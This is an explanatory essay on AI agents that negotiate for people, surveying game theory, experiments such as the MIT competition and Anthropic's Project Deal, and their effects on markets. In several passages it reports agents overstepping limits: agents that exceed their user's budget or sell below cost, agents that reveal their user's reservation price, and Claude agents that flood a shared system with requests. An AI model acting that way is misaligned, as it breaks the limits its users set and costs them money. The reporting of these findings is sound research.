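A tough agent is still the best reply to a mild one, so we can't assume that both users will choose mild agents. The game now has two stable outcomes, in which one user is tough and the other gives way. No surplus is lost in either, but each user wants to be the tough one, so both have reason to commit first and make sure the other side knows. If they choose at the same time and can't coordinate, there is also an equilibrium in which each picks a tough agent with probability 5/7. Each user's expected payoff is then $12.86, barely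 more than the $12 in the original game.

The economist Eric Rasmusen has modelled bargainers who choose how tough to be. If talks break down, someone who stood to gain $30 loses three times as much as someone who stood to gain $10, so she has less reason to push harder. In the basic version of his model, this leads to an even split, but talks still sometimes break down.

### Agents that can read each other's code

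Software could offer a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that when people act through delegates whose contracts are publicly known, those contracts can make any efficient outcome, such as mutual cooperation, the only equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs that can read each other's code. He called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. In the bicycle game, both users could submit this program:

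*If the other program is identical to this one, be mild. Otherwise, be tough.*

If the buyer and seller submit the same program, each copy detects the match and they split the $40 evenly. If the seller submits a program that is always tough, the buyer's program is tough too, and the seller gets $12 instead of $20. He therefore has no reason to switch to the tough program, even though the two sides deal only once and no court enforces a promise.

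This program is brittle because it turns tough if the other program's code has even one extra space. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less brittle design. With a small probability, say 5%, the program is mild whatever the other side does. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. Two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 20 levels on average, and both programs always end up mild. A program that is always tough gets about $12.90 against this one, which is still less than it would get by being mild.

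Letting agents read each other's code doesn't guarantee a fair split. Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can produce many outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if the other were trying to hurt her. In the bicycle game, each player can secure $12, so a pair of programs that gives the seller $27 and the buyer $13 can also be stable.

Program equilibrium is also hard to apply to language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody can reliably predict from these how a model will haggle. An agent could run a copy of its opponent to predict its behaviour, but a copy that includes the user's instructions may reveal her reservation price. The opponent must also prove that the program it discloses is the one actually bargaining. For now, program equilibrium is better evidence of what is possible with software than of how shopping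 agents will behave.

### The MIT competition

Most evidence on how language models bargain comes from experiments. The largest was a competition held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, modelled it on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma and "nice" strategies did well. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, who wrote instructions for negotiating agents and refined them in practice rounds. The agents then carried out 180,098 negotiations.

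In the preliminary rounds, agents bargained over a used lamp and a used table. The final had three settings. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, covered several issues, so the agents could also create value. For instance, a tenant who badly wants to move in early might accept a longer lease, which could leave both her and the landlord better off. Each agent met every other agent twice, and the researchers scored it on how much value it claimed, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied its opponent was and how quickly it finished.

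The researchers had the language model GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant forcefully pursuing one's own. An agent could be both warm and dominant. One called Therapist 2.0 was told, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also to use what it learned to get all the value it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

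Warm agents did better overall than cold agents, mainly because they reached deals significantly more often. When they did reach a deal in the rental and job negotiations, they earned fewer points than cold agents, but a higher deal rate can outweigh worse terms. Suppose a cold agent gains $22 from a deal but reaches one only 70% of the time, while a warm agent gains $18 and reaches one 95% of the time. The cold agent averages $15.40 per negotiation and the warm one $17.10. Dominant agents showed roughly the opposite pattern to warm agents, getting better terms when they reached a deal but more often ending up without one.

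The most extreme agent, called The Art of the Deal, was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and disregard fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. Warm agents seem to have avoided this by asking more questions, expressing more gratitude and using more positive language, all of which were associated with more deals in the transcripts. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared by working through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Some other successful tactics worked only on AI agents.

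These results are associations, because the researchers didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways, and the main statistical comparisons took only warmth and dominance into account. The scoring favoured warmth somewhat, since it rewarded agents for satisfying their opponents. But warm agents also claimed more value for themselves, so the scoring can't explain the whole advantage.

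The agents also had no past or future dealings with each other. Warmth could matter more between parties who expect to deal again. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, points out in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that it could matter less when one party has very poor alternatives, because that party may keep negotiating even if the other side is rude.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

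The MIT agents negotiated only with each other, so the competition can't show whether people would have done better. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares how 216 people, language models and custom statistical agents played the same bargaining game.

Three players each start with ten chips of each colour, and a game has two to four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain from a trade. The players take turns proposing trades, and the game ends after nine proposals. The human players received $4 plus their gain from one of their two games, and earned $12.24 on average.

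The researchers then replayed the human games, with the same chips and values, using groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts by treating every possible value of the other players' chips as equally likely and rules some out after each response. For example, if a player refuses to give two blue chips for three green ones worth $1.50 in total, the agent infers that each blue chip is worth at least 75 cents to her. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone will accept.

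The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off. Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in very different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted. But by giving chips away early, the models often left themselves unable to take a better offer later.

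The Bayesian agents succeeded even though they asked for more than they gave and other players often rejected their proposals. They were demanding only when they made an offer. When they received one, they accepted any trade that left them better off. A rejected proposal also used up only one of nine turns, whereas two tough agents in the bicycle game lose the whole deal. An agent can therefore ask for a lot without doing much harm if it is willing to settle.

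Qian and colleagues never had different kinds of players bargain with each other, so their experiment doesn't show how much a demanding agent would take from a generous one. The language models also date from 2024 and had only simple instructions, though asking them to consider several proposals before choosing one didn't help much. Newer models may well be less generous, but the experiment still shows that a group's total may not reveal how its members bargain. A company that tested GPT-4o agents only against each other could have concluded that they bargain as well as people, and then found that they gave too much away to a demanding supplier.

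### Giving away the limit

An agent can also lose the surplus by revealing its user's limit to the other side. If the cyclist's agent says that she would pay $80, a shrewd seller will ask for $80, and her gain disappears. Alavi and Nozari found that shopping agents could reveal a buyer's limit through the way they shopped, but agents often state the limit outright.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills, rent and second-hand goods. The agent under test has access to its user's limit and some of her private facts. The other side is a fixed program that makes concessions by rule and responds to what the agent reveals. If the agent states its user's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions.

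Because the program always responds in the same way, Liu could measure how much a disclosure reduces the user's gain. A rule-based agent written to negotiate carefully gained an average of 70% of the surplus available to its user. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent gained none of the surplus.

The 17 openly available language models in the test revealed the limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. All but one revealed it more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if she didn't get at least $145, and the provider paid $145. The agent probably meant the mention of a complaint as a threat, and a human negotiator might make the same mistake.

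These figures overstate what a disclosure would usually cost, because the simulated opponent exploits every disclosure it detects, while current language models often fail to use a limit they have learned. But the figures also miss implicit disclosures, because the test counts only explicit statements. If a buyer's agent offers $50, $60, $65 and $67.50, halving its increase each time, the seller can guess that it is heading for $70 even though it never stated a limit. Liu also tested no models from the leading companies' paid services and switched off extended reasoning in those that offered it, so the best current agents may disclose less.

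Telling an agent to be loyal and discreet doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and a checklist of duties made no significant difference to how often it represented its user properly. Stricter instructions reduced the breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. A separate program that checked the agent's binding actions blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't read messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from saying things it shouldn't.

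A more reliable method is to withhold the limit from the agent. The cyclist could tell it to pay at most $65, which also makes it the kind of tough delegate that Schelling described. Even if the agent reveals the $65, she still gains $15. But it would miss a deal with any seller whose lowest price is between $65 and $80, unless it asked her permission to pay more.

Withholding too much can also hurt the user, because parties negotiating over several issues often need to reveal what matters most to them. If the tenant never mentions that she wants to move in early, the landlord won't know to offer it in return for a longer lease. An agent should therefore say which issues matter to its user, but not how little the user would accept.

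### Procurement at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone

Large companies have used software to bargain with suppliers for several years. MIT Sloan says that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for such deals at scale, but gives no results. Walmart, the best-documented case, has more suppliers than its buyers can negotiate with individually, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that its system handles contracts on a scale that would be impractical for people.

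Walmart managers co-wrote a 2022 Harvard Business Review article about a trial in Canada of software from the company Pactum. The program chatted with human representatives of 89 suppliers and reached agreements with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. Walmart reported average savings of 1.5% and more time to pay. These figures warrant much the same caution as a vendor's claims, because Walmart was reporting on a system it had chosen to buy.

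Even a small saving can justify a negotiation if the negotiator costs almost nothing. On a $50,000 contract, 1.5% is $750, which could easily go on a professional buyer's pay for a few days of work. But the trial had no comparison group of similar suppliers who negotiated with a person, so it can't show whether the program bargained well or whether Walmart gained simply by asking.

The agreement rate is also hard to interpret because Walmart is such an important customer. A small supplier may accept worse terms from a program because losing Walmart would be a disaster, and Curhan says warmth matters less when there is this kind of imbalance. The same supplier might reject an identical offer from a smaller buyer.

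## What happens when one side has the better agent

Small suppliers may accept poor terms from Walmart because they depend on its orders. But two neighbours of equal standing may also get unequal results if one has a more capable agent. This difference is the agent quality gap, which researchers have measured in simulations and in one market with real goods.

### Project Deal

That market was Project Deal, which Anthropic ran for a week in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. The agents took turns in a channel of the office chat program, where they could list an item, make an offer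 or close a deal. Nobody could intervene, and the agents never asked for approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

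Random assignment let Anthropic compare how the same people did with each model. Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant took part in only 5.4 deals in the real market. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. In the most striking example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

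Participants made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each in the real market. At that rate, someone with Haiku would have lost about $14 to worse prices over the week and also missed some deals.

The price advantage depends on having a better agent than the other side. Anthropic estimates that two Opus agents would settle on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would, because the seller's gain and the buyer's gain nearly cancel out. If everyone upgraded, hardly anyone would get better prices. The extra deals could benefit everyone, but Opus agents may have won some of them by reaching buyers before Haiku agents did.

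The price estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they would be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, not just at haggling. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues. One had told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", whereas a professional seller would presumably give different instructions.

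### Why people rarely notice a worse deal

Participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

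In ordinary life, people with the weaker agent would have little chance of finding out that it got them a worse deal. Suppose a woman would sell her broken bicycle for as little as $30, and her agent gets $38. She has gained $8, the buyer is happy too, and the receipt doesn't show that another agent would have got $65. To know that, she would need to know the buyer's limit or see the same sale with a different agent. If her agent fails to find a buyer at all, she may conclude that nobody wants a broken bicycle.

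Project Deal's participants could see more than this, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets before asking them to rank the markets. But they were comparing whole collections of purchases and sales, and getting a lamp they loved could easily outweigh a few dollars. The sample was also only 28 people, at least 20 of whom would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users preferred it, a sample this small would reach 20 only about half the time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that people don't care which agent they get.

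If users can't recognise a bad result, they won't switch to a better agent, and developers have less reason to improve how their agents bargain. Independent testers could help by running the same sale with different models and publishing the prices, as Anthropic did.

### Phones, cars and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations over far more expensive goods. The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had nine language models haggle over 50 of them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated using GPT-4o. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

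OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and GPT-3.5 worst. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. When DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, and with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it rose to 17.4%.

In total dollars, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. Houses dominate these percentages, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. The sellers' figures compare sale prices, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) both describe the loss as lost profit. The percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If something costs the seller $80 and sells for $86 instead of $100, the price is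 14% lower but the profit drops by 70%, from $20 to $6.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points. This is probably because both agents started from the retail price, so the result depended mainly on how far the seller's agent lowered its price.

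*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a game in which one agent tries to raise money for a cause and the other has $100 and instructions to keep as much as it can. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in donations, while which agent asked explained only 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. An agent that doesn't give in easily may therefore protect its user better than one that argues well. Project Deal fits this pattern less well, because the buyer's model affected the price there almost as much as the seller's.

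Some agents in Zhu and colleagues' simulation made deals that their users had forbidden. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. GPT-3.5 did each in about 6% of cases, and no other model exceeded 5% on either measure. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

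Stronger negotiating models were not always better at staying within budget. The o3 model exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini also closed fewer deals.

Generous budgets caused different problems. No agent exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, but several weaker models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Average discounts were also nearly nine points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that agents with plenty of money settle too early. That is probably part of the explanation, but a buyer with a very low budget can only make a deal at a low price, so the discounts would differ somewhat even if every agent bargained equally hard.

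The worst of these failures may have disappeared with older models such as GPT-3.5, but the gaps remain. *AgenticPay* (2026), a newer benchmark for buying and selling agents, also reports substantial differences between models and between the roles of buyer and seller.

### Whether good instructions can replace a good model

Project Deal provides little evidence that better instructions can make up for a weaker model. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, such as the one who said to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

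Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was always $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned a larger bonus if their agents did better. The agents then negotiated with many opponents. Other participants haggled over the same car directly with each other.

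Agents built on the same technology produced results that varied at least as much as people's. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as the information and software that the agents shared, and often more. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63% of the variation in results, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. According to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference".

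Anthropic's experiment looked at one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, while Imas and colleagues looked at everything people wrote. "Negotiate hard" gives an agent little guidance. A playbook might set an opening offer of $18,300, increases of $200 and a limit of $20,500, and those numbers could easily change the price even if the tone didn't matter.

Anthropic's adjustment may hide an effect of this kind. Sellers who named higher prices in their interviews generally got more money, and naming a price is also an instruction, though these sellers may have owned better things. In the Camry experiment, everyone was selling the same car, so differences in the goods couldn't affect the results.

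Project Deal also measured the effect of the model much more precisely than the effect of aggressive instructions, because Anthropic could compare the same seller with both models but had to compare aggressive sellers with other people. Items were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus represented the seller, and 5.2 points more likely when the seller was aggressive. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results can't rule out that aggressive instructions matter about as much as the better model.

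The participants' motives also differed. Those in Chicago were paid to win. Anthropic's employees were dealing with colleagues, and some cared more about being friendly or funny.

Newer evidence suggests that guidance may matter less as models improve. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which an agent either received a written description of its user's preferences or could consult the user, played by another language model. Users got 13.7% more on average when the agent could consult them throughout, and 7.0% more when they answered questions only at the start. Those who replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

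Consulting the user increased the payout by 19.0% for Haiku 4.5 but by only 1.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5, an increase that could be due to chance. If capable models can work out a good strategy themselves, that would help explain why instructions mattered so little in Project Deal, where about three-quarters of the agents across the four markets ran on Opus. But the payout results cover only two models, and Pan and colleagues varied whether the agent could consult its user, not how well the user wrote instructions.

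A direct test would randomly assign both models and playbooks in the same market. Project Deal randomly assigned only the models, and each participant's instructions came from their own interview. An independent programmer has built a public version of the Camry experiment, *Haggle For Me, Computer*, which could make the results easier to check.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Some researchers expect differences in agent quality to widen economic inequality. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which wealthy people and companies buy better agents, use them to get better deals, and become wealthier. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people may also differ in whether they have an agent and in how many they can run. A landlord with a hundred agents could bargain with a hundred prospective tenants at once and accept the best offer.

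The loop can begin even if everyone can buy the same agent. Suppose a better agent costs $20 a month more and saves its user 2% on everything she negotiates. Upgrading saves her money only if she negotiates more than $1,000 of spending a month. A user with $5,000 of such spending gains $80 a month by upgrading. A user with $300 would lose $14, so she sensibly keeps the weaker agent and then gets worse prices whenever she deals with someone who has upgraded.

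Differences in agent quality between consumers and companies could matter more than differences among consumers. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers using small models on their phones to bargain with merchants running large models in data centres. Most shops sell at fixed prices, which limits the damage for now, but people do negotiate over cars, rents and salaries, where a few percent is a lot of money.

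The more hopeful forecast starts from the fact that many people bargain badly or not at all. Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) with Rusak and colleagues, told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that people use human intermediaries because it is cheaper than doing the work themselves, or because the intermediaries have expertise or more practice. He expects AI agents to be useful for the same reasons. Rich people can already hire a lawyer or a broker, so a cheap substitute should help everyone else more.

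Zhu and colleagues' results give this view some support. A shopper who never haggles pays $1,000 for the $1,000 product. GPT-3.5, the worst negotiator of the nine, would on average get it for $970 from a strong seller, and DeepSeek-R1 would get it for $939. Using even the worst agent would therefore save $30, about as much as the further $31 saved by switching to a good one. But this calculation leaves out failed negotiations and purchases that exceed the buyer's budget. If most customers began to haggle, sellers would have reason to raise their list prices, and people without agents would pay more than they do today.

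Agents could also help people whom sellers treat worse. In 1995, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman reported that car dealers around Chicago quoted lower prices to white men than to women and Black buyers, though all the buyers followed the same bargaining script. A dealer that receives messages from an agent may not know who the buyer is. But as Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment showed, an agent can reveal a lot about its user without naming her.

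In *Agentic Interactions*, people's gender also helped predict how well their agents did, even though nobody had told the agents about the people they represented. The pattern was sometimes the reverse of the one in negotiations between people. Delegation could therefore create a gender gap where there was none. Dolan (2026), in *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests*, describes recent research in which women who negotiated in person got the same financial results as men and left their counterparts more satisfied.

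Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. Pan and colleagues' figures provide weak evidence that better models need less guidance. If so, this skill will matter less, but the ability to pay for those models may matter more. There is hardly any direct evidence on how income affects people's results with agents. Project Deal involved employees of a single technology company, and Zhu and colleagues simulated their users, so neither can show how poorer people fare with the agents they would have.

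*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a baseline service that gives everyone a decent agent. The other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would be awkward for consumers, because a shopper with a basic agent might have to avoid the large merchants with the lowest prices. The paper also argues that agents could reduce an older inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users, so slowing the spread of agents could prolong it.

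A baseline agent might not have to be expensive. Sadab and colleagues took a small model that gave away 95% of its money in the fundraising game and trained it on the behaviour of two agents that never lost. Afterwards it gave away 1%. The model has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. But an agent in that game loses nothing by refusing every request, whereas a shopping agent that refused every offer would never buy anything.

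## What many agents do to a market together

A shopping agent that refuses every offer mostly hurts its own user. When thousands of agents search, haggle and set prices in the same market, they also affect people who never deal with them, including those who have no agent.

### Deals that were too small to negotiate

Suppose a man's parking space will be empty while he is away for the weekend. He would let someone use it for $4 or more, and a woman down the street would pay up to $14, so a deal would create a surplus of $10. But they would have to find each other, agree on a price and arrange payment. If that takes $15 worth of their time, the deal leaves them $5 worse off in total, so they don't bother. If their agents can do the same work for $1, the deal leaves them $9 better off.

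Transaction costs are the time, effort and money that people spend on finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms exist, since a firm that employs someone doesn't have to negotiate a new contract for every task. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, argue that agents could reduce transaction costs dramatically. Firms might then buy more of what they now make themselves, and people might attempt things that weren't worth the effort before.

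The parties to a deal with a surplus of $100 would have made it anyway, and they save $14. The new deals are those with a surplus between $1 and $15. Each adds less than $14, so they matter only if there are many. They also depend on trust. If the two neighbours each spend ten minutes checking the terms, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the checking costs $10. This brings the total cost to $11, and the deal is no longer worth making.

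Shahidi and colleagues expect other benefits too. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies would lose the profit they make from this if agents picked the right contracts. Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A jobseeker may not dare to ask about maternity leave, because the question could put an employer off. If every applicant's agent asks the same full list of permitted questions, her agent's questions reveal nothing about her.

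### When applications and offers are nearly free

Transaction costs also discourage people from wasting each other's time. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which jobseekers who had an algorithm's help with their writing were more likely to be hired, so each jobseeker has a good reason to use such help. But if applying takes almost no effort with an agent, employers may receive more applications than they can read, a problem called congestion.

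Suppose 200 people are looking for work and there are 100 openings. If each person applies for ten, each opening attracts 20 applications on average. If each person's agent applies for all 100, each opening attracts 200. At five minutes per application, the reading time for each opening rises from under two hours to nearly 17. There are still only 100 jobs, so the average applicant's chance of getting one remains 50%. One applicant can't fix this by applying for fewer jobs, because she would only reduce her own chances. Employers also lose information, because an application no longer suggests that the person wants that job in particular.

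Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme version in experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, agents had to get computing tasks through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

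A fee can discourage such floods. If each application cost 50 cents, applying for ten jobs would cost $5 and applying for all 100 would cost $50. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add charges or limits of this kind, and point out that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge programs for each visit. But a fee is hardest on people who are short of money, as many jobseekers are.

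Another option is to change how the market matches people. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant starts by applying only to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. An employer can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives, and the process ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than what they got.

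Few markets use this procedure, partly because it requires people to rank all their options. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could infer the rankings from conversations with their users. But the result would be stable only according to the agents' rankings, and in Anthropic's book swap, the agents' rankings agreed with the users' own on just 61% of pairs.

Sellers also have reason to make comparison harder as agents make it easier. A hotel that charges $90 plus a $35 "resort fee" looks cheaper than one that charges $115, until the agent finds the fee. Agents can read small print much faster than people, but a hotel can reveal the fee only at checkout, or quote a different price to each customer. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, but the differences have largely persisted.

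Easier search can even raise prices when products differ. If an agent finds the one second-hand bicycle in the city that fits its user perfectly, she will pay more for it than for an ordinary one nearby. She may still be better off, but the seller can take part of the gain. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

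Agents will make mistakes in any market, but the mistakes don't necessarily distort prices. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which prices remain sound. The market must be large enough that no single buyer can move the price much, and the agents' mistakes must be independent of each other and average to zero.

Suppose 10,000 households each want two kilos of coffee a month, and each household's agent is equally likely to order one kilo too many or one too few. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by √10,000, or 100 kilos, which is 0.5% of the 20,000 kilos the households want. The roasters hardly notice so small a difference, although every household notices that it has the wrong amount of coffee.

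If all the agents run on one model and make the same error, the total is off by 10,000 kilos, or 50%. Prices would then jump or collapse even though nobody's taste for coffee had changed, and growers might plant too much or too little.

Even a weak correlation between the agents' errors can make the total unreliable. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the total is typically off by about 3,160 kilos, or 16%. Adding more households barely reduces this percentage, because their agents' errors are correlated too.

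The errors also have to average to zero in what agents buy, not just in what they believe. Suppose a gadget costs $60 and is worth $50 to everyone, so nobody should buy it. If half of the agents overestimate its value by $20 and half underestimate it by $20, their average estimate is right, but half of them buy the gadget.

Shared errors can occasionally help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which distortions in agents' choices or recommendations push prices down. For example, suppose a company with no costs sells an app to two equally large groups, one that would pay up to $100 and one that would pay up to $40. For every pair of customers, one from each group, it earns $100 by charging $100 and $80 by charging $40, so it charges $100 and no customer gains anything. Now suppose every agent mistakenly refuses to pay more than $70, even when the customer would gain by paying more. The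 company can then earn at most $70 per pair by selling only to the first group, so it charges everyone $40, and each customer in the first group gains $60.

### How alike agents are

Whether errors cancel out depends on how similarly agents behave. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

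Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are below 0.2. But two metaphors about time share a subject and a form even if their ideas are different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers, so nobody knows whether people would have been more varied.

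Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most of the others showed less agreement.

Both studies measured writing rather than the choices a market depends on. The experiments on shopping agents suggest that models share some errors but not others. Models from different makers favoured different positions on a shop's page, so those errors would partly cancel out in a market where people use several models. But every model in those tests preferred descriptions written by a language model, and a mix of models wouldn't cancel out that preference.

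Agents that share one model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 Claude agents on the same programming project, 18 of them independently gave their copy of the work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different users and histories and won't all be Claude, but still much less than people would in the same situation.

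### High prices without an agreement

Sellers use agents too, and these can arrive at a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than competition would produce. Suppose two shops each pay $10 for the same lamp. Every day, 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than $18. If both shops charge $18, each earns 50 × $8 = $400 a day.

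One shop could cut its price to $17 and earn 100 × $7 = $700. But suppose the cut starts a price war the next day, when both shops charge $11 and earn $50 each, before they return to $18. The shop that cut its price gains $300 on the first day and loses $350 on the second. If it expects this response, it has no reason to cut its price, and both shops can keep charging $18 without communicating.

More sellers make high prices harder to sustain. With eight shops, each earns only $100 a day at $18, so a shop that cuts its price to $17 gains $600. A day of price war costs each shop $87.50, so the war would have to last seven days to make the cut unprofitable.

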